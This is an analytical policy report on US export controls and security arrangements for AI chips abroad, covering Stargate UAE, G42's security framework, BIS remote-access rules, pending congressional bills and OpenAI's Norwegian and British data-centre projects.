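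An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives companies from Macau or the D:5 countries, including China, more than 12 million points of total processing performance. BIS used the same measure of computing power for its earlier quotas. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to TechCrunch figures in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is about 0.3 percent of the capacity Epoch AI expects in the first two buildings of Stargate UAE.

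Even at peak speed, 750 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, the Biden rule's threshold for a controlled model. The new limit should therefore prevent a Chinese company from training a frontier model at one site without a licence. The company could still do smaller jobs there, such as adapting an existing model or running a finished one. BIS adds up the computing power of data centres linked to work as a single system, but a customer could rent a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites.

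The rule also applies to chips already abroad. According to WilmerHale, if a data centre starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold, the change of use counts as a new transfer and needs BIS's permission, even if the operator did not import the chips. Data centres run by American companies are not exempt. Operators already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a licence.

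BIS also requires exporters to keep records of how a foreign data centre vets its clients, including whether anyone from Macau or a D:5 country owns or controls them, directly or indirectly. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, the exporter must resolve that warning sign before shipping, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Nvidia, whose chips the data centres need, therefore has a part in policing them. But a false ownership record could still mislead both the data centre and Nvidia.

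One exemption covers systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as those used by online shops and social media companies. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. Chips used for ranking can also train models, so someone would have to check what the customer runs.

The rule may also face a legal challenge. BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale says it is unclear whether BIS has authority to impose every part of the rule. Morrison Foerster calls several of BIS's claims about past rentals "contestable".

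If OpenAI uses the whole Stargate UAE cluster, rented access is a smaller danger there than elsewhere on the planned campus, because there would be no outside tenants to vet. Someone who uses ChatGPT from China through a false account gets answers from a model but does not control the chips and cannot train a model on them. The danger is greater with the chips that G42 would own under the reported quota, since Core42 rents out computing power.

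### People and equipment inside the site

An employee or contractor inside a data centre could help China even if no chips left the site and the operator had no Chinese customers. Patel and colleagues list bribery and planting job candidates among the methods. A technician with a key to the hall might connect a device to a server, and an administrator might copy files or create an account for an outsider. Equipment can also give outsiders access. A network switch, for example, may contain a hidden flaw or let its manufacturer log in for maintenance. An intruder could take customers' data, software or a model's weights.

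Insiders can also defeat the other checks. An employee who knows when inspectors are coming can conceal that a rack is missing, and one with physical access can falsify the telemetry. A sales manager can approve a shell company as a customer. Sacks's rack count is reliable only if the staff who let inspectors in are honest.

Patel and colleagues recommend background checks, training to recognise insider threats, and recording the areas in and around the data centre. They also suggest monitoring and slowing the channels through which someone could copy weights, since a sudden increase in outgoing traffic may indicate theft. These measures make an attack harder, but a background check mainly finds past problems and won't reveal an employee who is bribed or threatened a year later.

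Patel and colleagues also want American and Emirati intelligence agencies to cooperate on screening. This is sensible, as local agencies know most about people who live in the UAE. But Sheikh Tahnoon's double role creates a conflict of interest. If Emirati agencies found a problem with a G42 employee, they would have to report it to their American partners and so harm a company controlled by one of their most senior officials.

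The direct involvement of leading American companies does not ensure that the chips are "fully protected from diversion or unauthorized access", although the UAE's ambassador to Washington argued that it does, according to UAE Perspectives. American operators can control the software and accounts on their own machines, and Cisco's role as a supplier reduces the risk from network equipment. But the operators have less control over the building staff, whom Khazna says it employs itself, or over the companies those staff hire. The alleged transfer of G42 technology to Huawei, which G42 denies, would have been a leak of this kind. There is not enough public information to judge how likely such a leak is.

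### The two bills in Congress

The agreement leaves most of these checks to the two governments, and members of both American parties want to write some of them into law. To address diversion, the Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to bar companies from exporting advanced chips unless there is a way to verify where the chips are. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced it in the House on the day of the signing in Abu Dhabi, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

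The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), its Republican chairman, Brian Mast, said that a country that exports advanced chips needs confidence that they "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military". If the alleged scheme took place, it shows that diversion can involve senior people at a large American supplier, but not that the UAE is a likely route.

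The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately disagreed, and recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine. Its later decision to require tracking software from neoclouds makes Foster's account more believable.

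The version the committee approved has gaps. It lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, so inspections could replace location signals. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal expertise, points out that the text describes those inspections only as "periodic", while nuclear inspectors rely on random or short-notice visits because a warning gives people time to hide evidence. The committee's text also gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. If the final law keeps that deadline and the president signs it in December 2026, the requirement might not apply until December 2027. Epoch AI expects Stargate UAE to reach its full gigawatt a month later, so most of its chips could arrive before the rule applies to them.

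The Chip Security Act would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, according to Eastland. It is not yet law, but Eastland reports that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval it needed on 3 December.

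The Remote Access Security Act, the bill BIS had wanted, has made less progress. It would let BIS apply existing export controls to the remote use of American technology where that use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 and sent it to the Senate Banking Committee, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate has not voted on it, and the bill will lapse if it does not pass before a new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027.

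Part of its purpose may survive in the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and also contains provisions against Chinese use of chips in overseas data centres. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that, according to Mast, the White House added provisions of this kind. Congressional leaders have approved this act for the defence bill too. If it becomes law with those provisions, it might settle some of the doubts about BIS's authority.

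Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who supports the bills, wants every chip that leaves the United States to carry a tag showing which country it goes to. A tag would help against diversion, but it would not reveal a Chinese tenant or a dishonest employee.

### Emirati money and the Trump family

Critics have also questioned whether the Trump administration had a private interest in the agreement. The Trump family founded World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company, with the family of Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy. On 1 May 2025, two weeks before the AI agreement, one of the company's founders announced that MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, would use its digital dollar to invest $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The issuer of such a currency holds real dollars against it and keeps the interest, which on $2 billion could amount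 to tens of millions of dollars a year for as long as the digital dollars stayed in circulation.

The New York Times examined the crypto and chip deals together in *Anatomy of Two Giant Deals* (2025) and found no evidence that the two sides had explicitly traded one for the other.

The Wall Street Journal reported a more direct link in *'Spy Sheikh' Bought Secret Stake in Trump Company* (2026). According to the newspaper, an investment company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon agreed four days before Trump's inauguration to buy 49 percent of World Liberty for $500 million. The first payment included $187 million for Trump family entities. Warren called the arrangement corrupt and demanded that the administration reverse its decision to sell AI chips to the UAE.

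World Liberty said that neither Trump nor Witkoff had taken part in the sale and that the sale was unrelated to chip policy. The White House denied any conflict of interest. Trump told reporters that he had not known about the investment and that his family handled such matters.

The reports establish that the money and the chip agreement came close together in time, but not that the money bought the agreement. The administration also had public reasons to sign, including American sales and competition with China. Even if there was no bargain, the reported payments matter for enforcement. Officials who answer to the president decide whether to inspect G42's data centres, refuse its licences or accuse it of a breach, and the president's family company reportedly took hundreds of millions of dollars from an investor tied to G42's chairman.

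## Chip licences and G42's security environment, October 2025 to spring 2026

In autumn 2025 the Commerce Department began approving the chip exports promised in the May agreement. It approved exports for American buyers first and for G42 in November.

### Licences for American companies

By its own account, Microsoft was the first company to win a chip licence for the UAE from the Trump administration. The Commerce Department approved it in September 2025, and Microsoft announced it on 3 November. The licence covers GB300 chips with the combined computing power of 60,400 A100s, a chip Nvidia released in 2020. Licences from the Biden administration had already let Microsoft build up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the country. Microsoft uses its chips there to serve models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others.

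The Associated Press reported a shipment of more than 60,000 Nvidia chips, according to Fortune's *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025), but that figure is in A100 equivalents. On the measure BIS uses, an H100 counts as about three A100s, and a GB300 as roughly two to two and a half H100s. Microsoft's licence therefore allows fewer than 10,000 GB300s.

Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025), published on 10 October, reported that the first exports under the May agreement were worth several billion dollars and were for American customers, including Oracle, one of the two companies due to operate Stargate UAE. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and it is unclear whether the total included Microsoft's licence. A month after the report, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called his company's approval a "first step" towards approvals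 for other large American firms. Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access* (2025) listed Oracle among the companies he had in mind, which is hard to reconcile with Oracle already holding a licence.

G42 was not among the buyers approved in October, although Sheikh Tahnoon and G42 executives had repeatedly travelled to Washington that year to press for chips. A G42 spokesperson pointed to security measures "built specifically to meet and exceed license conditions", according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). Those measures had already helped G42 obtain Nvidia chips under President Biden, and Semafor (2024) reported an approval that included a sizable order of H100s. The measures already met industry standards, so G42 had few improvements left to offer.

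Smith, who sits on G42's board, said the company had made "enormous progress" on compliance, according to ARY News' *Microsoft to invest over $15 billion in UAE*. He wouldn't predict when G42 would receive its licence.

### Approval for G42

Commerce granted the licence nine days later, on 19 November (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). It allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Because the limit is set in GB300 equivalents, G42 could buy a larger number of weaker chips. On paper, G42 was allowed about four times as much computing power as Microsoft had been in September.

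The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* gives the published conditions in two sentences. Both companies must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" and will monitor compliance. The second sentence suggests that the two sides were still working out some details when Commerce announced the approval.

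The other terms of G42's licence remain secret, including where it may install the chips, which customers may use them, what it must report and how often, and whether American officials may enter the data halls without notice. The public also does not know how long the approval lasts or what would be grounds for suspending it. Outsiders therefore cannot judge these terms, whereas BIS published the requirements of its 2024 scheme for validated data centres before anyone joined it.

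G42 announced no new safeguard between the October setback and the November approval. Either Washington's priorities changed or G42 accepted terms that neither side has disclosed. Rachel Ziemba, a geopolitical risk analyst, had suggested to Semafor that the applications were delayed simply because the administration had too few people to handle them.

### How much of Stargate UAE 35,000 chips would fill

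A GB300 rack holds 72 chips and draws about 140 kilowatts. G42's 35,000 chips would fill 486 racks and draw about 68 megawatts. That is about a third of the 200 megawatts planned for the first phase of Stargate UAE and 7 percent of the full gigawatt.

If the 200 megawatts covers the racks alone, the first phase has room for about 1,430 racks, or 103,000 chips. If it also covers cooling and electrical losses, and these add a quarter to the racks' consumption, only 160 megawatts would remain for computing, and G42's chips would use just over 40 percent of that. Epoch AI's estimate of 253,000 H100 equivalents for the same two buildings implies between 100,000 and 125,000 GB300s, which supports the lower share, calculated with all 200 megawatts going to the racks.

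G42's November approval covers less than half of the chips in the first phase. The rest, at least 50,000 chips and probably nearly 70,000, also need licences. If G42 is to own all the hardware, as Epoch AI thinks likely, it would need a second approval, probably about twice as large as the first. If Oracle buys the rest, the licences reported in October might cover them. Their share of Epoch AI's $7.6 billion cost estimate for the two buildings, about two-thirds, would be roughly $5 billion, which is close to the "several billion dollars" that Bloomberg reported. But Bloomberg did not say how much of that sum was Oracle's or which sites the chips were for.

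It is also uncertain whether G42's 35,000 chips are going to Stargate UAE. G42 (2025) responded to the approval by saying it would speed up projects "including Stargate UAE" and support work with Microsoft, AMD and others. Core42 could put some of the chips in its own cloud. If Oracle bought chips for Abu Dhabi and later sold them to G42, that transfer between users might need a new licence. The July 2026 rule let some recipients in the UAE receive chips without individual licences.

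### The Regulated Technology Environment

The Regulated Technology Environment (RTE) predates Stargate UAE. In October 2024 Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, described it as a "fully guarded, fully open management system" (The National, 2024). He said it was open to the American government, which could see what products, people and software entered the country and how G42 used them.

Core42 also sells a commercial product called an RTE, which keeps customers' data inside the country and acts as a "sovereign wrapper" around Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Circuit's *Core42 walks tightrope between AI growth and global regulation*. Governments buy it to meet their own rules on where data may be stored. Semafor traced G42's work on secure systems to 2018, when the American Cloud Act required technology companies to hand over customer data in criminal cases, even data held abroad. The UAE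 saw the law as a threat to its control of its own data. G42 began by protecting data from foreign governments, but now promises Washington a detailed view of its data centres. It can do both if Washington sees only the machines, the accounts and the amount of use, but the promises would conflict if Washington wanted to know what a customer was doing with a model.

G42 published its fullest list of controls in late February 2026, when it announced a second layer called the Assurance Compute Framework. It described the RTE as an existing system and most of the second layer as planned. The table combines that list with Semafor's reporting.

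| Control | Status in spring 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of computing from cameras, cooling and other systems | Running | G42 and unnamed sources, reported by Semafor |
| Screening of staff, visitors and customers | Running | The same |
| Logs and live monitoring of activity | Running | The same |
| Controls based on the US standard NIST SP 800-53 | Running | G42 only; no public assessment |
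| Checks on the chips' location | Planned | G42 |
| Cryptographic tracking of use | Planned | G42; the UAE embassy describes it as already in place |
| Common operating picture shared with US officials | Under discussion | US State Department |

The servers run on separate systems from the cameras, cooling and other building equipment, which often have weaker security. Without this separation, an intruder who took over a cooling controller could use it to try to reach the servers. Separation could also let Khazna's employees monitor the building without having access to customers' machines. According to Semafor, G42 built its newer sites with Western hardware and removed every part with Chinese ties from older ones, even unplugged parts. It also encrypts data to FIPS 140-2, an American government standard for encryption products. Semafor calls this "military-level", but civilian agencies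 and banks use the same standard, and a newer version has since replaced it.

G42 screens workers and visitors, and it bars Chinese nationals from working at the data centres. The ban is easy to enforce, but nationality is a poor guide to loyalty, since anyone recruiting a spy could choose an applicant with another passport. G42 also lists "strict authorization protocols", meaning that screened employees may access only certain areas or systems. It does not say who grants that access or whether an American partner can veto it.

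G42 has not published the rules it uses to screen customers. The important details are how far up a customer's chain of owners it looks, whether it repeats the check after a takeover, and whether it asks about its customers' own clients. Alvarez & Marsal, an American professional services firm, uses the term "vicarious use" for cases where a legitimate company rents chips and then sells a service to someone G42 would have refused. The firm acknowledges in *Verifying the Stack* (2026) that this is difficult to observe in real time.

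Sensors and software record activity inside the data halls, and unusual changes in computing load might reveal a customer building a model large enough to raise security concerns. Monitoring should catch a large training run because the load stays high for weeks. It would be much less useful against a customer who rents a few hundred chips to adapt an existing model, because that looks like ordinary commercial use.

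**NIST SP 800-53** is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls for federal computer systems. It covers areas such as access, staff vetting, record-keeping and physical protection. An organisation chooses a low, moderate or high set of controls and has someone check that they work. FedRAMP High, which the Biden rule would have required, uses the high set.

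G42 says only that the RTE incorporates controls aligned with the catalogue's "principles". That could mean a complete high-level set or a selection of the easier controls, and no public document shows which. This gap is probably the easiest to close, because G42 could publish a summary of an assessor's findings without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

### Tracking use and the common operating picture

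The Assurance Compute Framework is meant to extend the RTE from guarding the chips to recording what they do. G42 presented it as a contribution to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains for AI and chips. The UAE had joined on 15 January 2026, according to Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica*. G42 hopes other members will copy the framework.

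One part would verify where the chips are and who physically controls them, but G42 has not explained how. The signal-delay test that BIS suggested in the AI diffusion rule would work if the trusted server were outside G42's control.

The more ambitious part would use cryptography to track computing "across regulated clusters", with "token-level" records. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. G42 has not defined "token-level" or published a design. In one plausible system, each server would sign a record of how many tokens it processed, for which account and with which model. Each record would include a code computed from the previous one, so deleting or altering an entry would leave a visible break. An auditor could then compare the recorded work with the amount the chips could have done. A large shortfall might mean that the chips had been idle or that someone had used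 them without recording the work.

Such records would make it hard to hide a customer after the fact. But they would not show who was behind a false account, because the system would record the false name. Their reliability would also depend on who held the signing keys, since an operator with the keys could write false entries from the start.

G42 proposes a "common operating picture", a military term for a single display that gives every commander the same information. It would continuously show where the American chips are, who controls them and what uses are authorised.

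Accounts of progress on the common operating picture don't match. In November 2025 G42 said the chip licences built on a common operating picture "developed through close U.S.–UAE collaboration". Three months later it said the framework would establish one. In November it may have meant only that the two governments understood each other. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, in a version online in August 2026, uses the present tense to describe the tracking of every token and workload. G42 had said it intended to do this tracking, and a company has little reason to understate its own security, so the embassy's description is premature unless G42 completed the system in the meantime.

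Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised the plan at a House hearing in February 2026, calling it a pilot "on a voluntary basis" (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work in field of AI*). If the plan is voluntary, G42 could abandon it without breaking its licence, unless the licence's secret conditions also require it. The Next Web described the monitoring as built to Washington's specification, which suggests that G42 had less choice than Helberg implied.

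Helberg also told the hearing, according to the embassy's quotation, that the system would give American policymakers "total transparency" about clusters "used and owned by G42". Stargate UAE may not fit that description, because OpenAI is to use it and Oracle may own some of the chips. The system that Washington has praised most might therefore cover Core42's cloud but not the largest site in the country. OpenAI and Oracle would keep their own records at that site, but nobody has promised to share them with the US government.

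The May 2025 framework between the United States and the UAE called for a working group to be set up within 30 days, according to the text published by Zawya. An interagency working group met on 26 March 2026, ten months after the agreement, but it is unclear whether it had met before. According to a State Department statement released on 6 April, the United States reaffirmed the UAE's access to American AI chips "with demonstrable security compliance", and the two sides agreed to deepen their technical exchanges on export controls and investment screening (Bloomberg, *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting*, 2026).

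The State Department acknowledged G42's progress in building its "already operational" RTE. This is the clearest official confirmation that the RTE exists, though it came from the department that handles relations with the UAE, not the one that enforces export controls. The statement described the common operating picture only as an additional mechanism that G42 and its American partners were still "exploring".

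### Who checks G42

G42 says the RTE's approval was based on BIS guidelines, and Alvarez & Marsal call the RTE "US government-validated". Neither has published the approval, the tests behind it or the name of the official who gave it.

BIS has the legal authority to check buyers. It sometimes examines them before granting a licence, and afterwards it can visit sites, audit records and follow up tips or intelligence. *Digitizing Export Controls*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls this approach "largely analog". It suits a machine tool, which an inspector can find in the same factory a year later, but a computing cluster can change customers in an afternoon, so a visit or a paper audit shows only a small part of how it has been used. BIS said it would monitor G42 on an ongoing basis, which could mean anything from a live data feed to a report every six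 months.

Microsoft may also act as a check on G42. Its 2024 agreement with G42 gave it the right to audit how G42 used the technology, according to The Next Web. Microsoft says the two companies have built a compliance system based on industry auditing standards. It has not published any audit results, and it remains an investor in G42.

Semafor reports that G42 has also hired US Department of Defense contractors to attack its data centres and look for weaknesses. This tests security better than reviewing a written policy would, because the contractors have to try to get in. But G42 chose the contractors and receives their findings, so outsiders don't know whether they got in or whether G42 fixed the weaknesses they found.

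A stronger arrangement exists in Saudi Arabia, where King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) runs a supercomputer under an American export licence. The Commerce Department approved Alvarez & Marsal as the project's outside security consultant. In its paper on AI exports, the firm argues that such a reviewer should have continuous access and a duty to report problems, but it does not name one for G42.

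They disclose a commercial interest in the idea, and that they helped to design and implement the RTE while at another firm. Their paper is still useful on the technical limits, where they have less reason to exaggerate. They write that verifying how customers use chips "remains only partially solved". Reading customers' inputs and outputs would breach confidentiality and might break data laws in the Gulf. Measuring the workload from outside protects privacy but reveals less. Hardware that certifies which program is running without exposing the data could reduce this trade-off, but the operator would still have to decide who gets an account.

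Their evidence that G42's framework works is weaker. They cite the quality of Med42 and JAIS 2, two AI models that G42 built "operating under" the Assurance Compute Framework. By the dates in their own footnotes, G42's affiliate M42 announced Med42 in October 2023 and JAIS 2 came out in December 2025. G42 announced its intention to develop the framework only in February 2026. They also cite the high world ranking of a Core42 supercomputer, but it is in Buffalo, New York, where no export licence is needed. At most, these examples show that G42 can build good models while it follows security rules, not that the rules would stop a theft or expose a hidden customer.

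### What a breach would cost

The most direct penalty would be for BIS to revoke a chip licence or refuse the next one, since G42 has no other supplier for computing on this scale. The threat is strongest before the chips are delivered. The first 200 megawatts need about 100,000 chips and the full gigawatt about half a million, so G42 has a strong reason to behave well until most of them have arrived. After that, BIS could withhold only spare parts and later generations of chips.

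Fines are smaller. In February 2026 BIS fined Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, $252 million for illegal exports. Alvarez & Marsal describe this as the second-largest civil penalty in the bureau's history. The fine equals about 3 percent of Epoch AI's cost estimate for the first two buildings of Stargate UAE. The legal maximum is twice the value of the transaction, so a violation involving all 35,000 chips could in theory bring a fine of more than a billion dollars. American prosecutors can also bring criminal charges, as they did in the Super Micro case. Prosecutors could reach G42's data centres in Texas and New York more easily than its managers in Abu Dhabi.

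Any of these steps would also hurt American companies. If BIS cut off G42 while OpenAI was serving customers from Stargate UAE, OpenAI could lose capacity it couldn't quickly replace. Officials would be accusing a company led by the UAE's national security adviser. A small or ambiguous breach would probably bring a private complaint and a promise to improve.

Revoking a licence would not switch off a chip that is already running. Alvarez & Marsal mention a government order of June 2026 that led an American AI company to disable two of its models for every customer on the same day. They tell operators that computing power inside their own secure boundary doesn't carry that risk. That protection is a weakness for Washington, which would have to ask G42 to turn the machines off. Alvarez & Marsal report that the sponsor of the Chip Security Act has suggested chips that work only while they hold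 a valid, time-limited cryptographic licence. BIS could then stop a cluster by declining to renew its licences, but the bill's current text doesn't require such chips.

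## The Norwegian and British sites and other projects abroad, July 2025 to 2026

The US government had much less control over the two European data centres that OpenAI announced after Stargate UAE. Exporters could ship advanced AI chips to a Norwegian or British company without a licence, so BIS had no licence to attach conditions to. OpenAI is not known to have signed a contract for capacity at either site.

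### Stargate Norway

OpenAI announced Stargate Norway in July 2025. The site is at Kvandal, outside Narvik, a town north of the Arctic Circle with a cool climate and cheap hydropower. Nscale, a British company founded in 2024 that builds data centres and rents out AI chips, would design and build it. Nscale expected to own it equally with Aker, a Norwegian industrial group. The partners planned 230 megawatts, hoped to add another 290 later, and aimed to install 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026.

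OpenAI committed to very little in Norway. It wrote that it "welcomes the opportunity to be an initial offtaker", or one of the first customers, with an option to buy more over time. It had agreed to operate the Abu Dhabi cluster with Oracle, but in Norway it would have been only a tenant, alongside others. Nscale and Aker promised Norwegian start-ups and researchers priority access, and planned to offer surplus capacity to users in Britain, the Nordic countries and the rest of northern Europe.

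Microsoft was the first customer to sign. In September 2025, two months after the launch, Nscale announced that the joint venture had agreed a multi-billion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft from Narvik. Aker also bought a 9.3 percent stake in Nscale that month for $285 million in cash and land, including the Narvik site, according to Bloomberg's *UK's Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025). In March 2026 Nscale absorbed the joint venture, and Aker became Nscale's largest shareholder.

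In mid-April 2026 Nscale announced that Microsoft would rent 30,000 more chips at Narvik, on top of its earlier $6.2 billion commitment. The chips are Vera Rubins, Nvidia's successor to the Blackwell generation. OpenAI had been in talks about capacity there but had not reached an agreement, according to unnamed insiders cited in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). Neither company has said publicly why the talks failed.

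OpenAI did not describe this as a withdrawal. "We are moving ahead with our plans in Norway," a spokesperson said, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*, adding that OpenAI would work with Microsoft to get computing power there, as it already did elsewhere. Knobloch, in *Microsoft takes over OpenAI data center in Norway*, reports that a spokesperson also told Bloomberg the company was still looking at an agreement for Norwegian capacity. These statements can both be true if OpenAI uses some of Microsoft's chips while it considers renting its own. In September, Fenstad (2026), in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*, still called OpenAI a customer of the site, but cited no contract and may have been relying on the original plan.

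The building work is also late. A photo caption in *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland* (Valle, 2026) gives 2027 as the date for the first Narvik data centre, so the partners will miss their target of 100,000 chips by the end of 2026. According to Fenstad, by September the contractor Hent had orders for three buildings totalling 100 megawatts and planned to finish them in 2027.

Microsoft's second order could fill all three buildings. EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) describes a Saudi order that allows 70 megawatts for about 21,000 Vera Rubin chips. At that rate, Microsoft's 30,000 chips would need about 100 megawatts, leaving 130 megawatts of the original plan to hold its first order. If OpenAI wanted a large block of its own at Narvik, it would probably have to wait for the 290-megawatt extension.

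### Stargate UK

OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale announced Stargate UK on 16 September 2025, around the time of President Trump's state visit. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) that it would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 Nvidia chips in the first quarter of 2026, and perhaps 31,000 over time. If they were GB300s, the first 8,000 would draw about 16 megawatts and the full 31,000 about 60 megawatts, a small fraction of the gigawatt planned in Abu Dhabi.

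The British project had a different purpose from the Norwegian one. OpenAI wanted its models to run in Britain for work "where jurisdiction matters", and listed critical public services, research, national security partnerships and regulated industries such as finance. Nscale called these "sovereign workloads".

The partners planned to use several sites but named only Cobalt Park, in the north-east of England. It had about 35 megawatts of data-centre capacity in April 2026, with no planning applications for more and no construction under way, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK*. The existing buildings could have held the first 8,000 chips if enough space was free, but not 31,000.

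OpenAI paused Stargate UK on 9 April 2026, just after the quarter in which it had hoped to start. It said it would go ahead under the "right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI hits the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure project* reports that OpenAI was still expanding in London, where it plans its largest research hub outside the United States, and still working with the government on AI in public services.

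The complaint about regulation is the less convincing of its two reasons. Computer Weekly connected it mainly to copyright. The government had planned to let AI developers train models on copyrighted works without permission, but after protests from musicians and other artists it adopted a holding position in March that did not allow this. Stargate UK, however, was meant to run finished models for British users, so a rule about training data has little direct effect on it. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called the argument "laughable", since other European countries have similar copyright disputes. He thought energy prices and overstretched investment plans might well have deterred the company.

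OpenAI was cutting back elsewhere too. Al-Eqtisadiah, a Saudi business newspaper, reported that OpenAI had told investors in February it would spend about $600 billion on infrastructure by 2030, after earlier indicating long-term commitments of $1.4 trillion. In March, OpenAI and Oracle reportedly dropped an expansion of their campus in Abilene, Texas. Microsoft took over a Texas project that developers had planned for the same two companies. British energy prices and copyright law cannot explain those decisions. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer of the British government, told Computer Weekly that OpenAI was probably limiting its risks before going public, and perhaps also pressing the government for clearer support.

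Other companies' decisions provide mixed evidence about British conditions. Google agreed to rent Nscale capacity in west London, according to an unnamed person quoted by Bloomberg. ITPro described this as the capacity that OpenAI had given up, but Knobloch, summarising the Bloomberg report, calls it a separate data centre. Either way, a large American company apparently thought that British computing power was worth its price. But in October 2026 Microsoft pulled out of a data centre that Nscale was planning in Loughton, north-east of London, as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026). Seglsten (2026), in *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt*, attributes the withdrawal to a long delay in the site's power supply, whereas OpenAI had complained about the price of power.

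In July the Guardian reported that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key Stargate UK site before announcing the project, according to *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (Stan, 2026). An earlier investigation had found that the site of a planned supercomputer was a scaffolding yard. That site was probably Loughton, which Nscale was developing with Microsoft and treated as separate from Stargate UK. The missing visit matters for security because it is hard to judge a building's entrances, neighbours or staff without going there. But OpenAI had promised only to explore buying capacity, so the report mostly shows how early it announced the project.

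### Security compared with Abu Dhabi

An American laboratory can trust Britain and Norway much more easily than the UAE. Both belong to NATO, and Britain is also in the Five Eyes, the group of English-speaking countries whose intelligence agencies share most of what they collect. Neither government has the conflict of interest that Sheikh Tahnoon's double role creates in Abu Dhabi, so their security services could freely warn their American counterparts about a suspicious data-centre employee. The risk of military attack is also lower. Narvik is roughly 500 kilometres from the Russian border, but attacking it would mean attacking a NATO member.

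However, the partners published less about security in Europe than G42 has in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI's announcements of the two projects contain no security terms, such as a standard for the buildings, a process for screening staff or customers, or an outside assessor. Only the general rule on access in OpenAI's security statement for its overseas programme would have applied. The British government's memorandum with OpenAI covered security research, but Computer Weekly reported that OpenAI labelled its commitments non-binding.

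This is partly because the American government did not ask for such details. G42 needed licences and described its Regulated Technology Environment in public largely to show Washington that it deserved them, whereas Nscale did not have to persuade BIS. Detailed terms would also normally come in the final contract, and OpenAI never signed one at Narvik or, as far as is known, in Britain. Nobody outside the talks can tell whether OpenAI would have demanded stricter protection than an ordinary cloud customer would.

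The lack of published customer checks is a particular weakness at Narvik because Nscale and Aker intended to offer surplus capacity to outside users across northern Europe. Narvik also has no equivalent of the limit on tenants in the May 2025 agreement. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access partly makes up for this because it applies worldwide, but screening customers below its threshold is still left to Nscale.

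Nscale also has a short record for a company with so much to protect. At Glomfjord, further south in Norway, it was running 30 megawatts in prefabricated units, according to Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding*, while the first plan for Narvik was almost eight times as large. Nscale lost $1.02 billion in six months as it prepared to sell shares in New York, according to *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026). It had contracts worth $103.4 billion with Microsoft and Anthropic, another American AI laboratory, but still had no committed financing for a $44.6 billion project for Anthropic.

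These finances could strengthen or weaken security. A company that depends on two customers will probably agree to their security demands, and both customers have a great deal to lose from a theft. But a company short of cash also wants to open its halls and collect rent as soon as it can, and thorough staff checks and penetration tests take time. Microsoft's terms with Nscale are not public, so it is hard to say which pressure is stronger.

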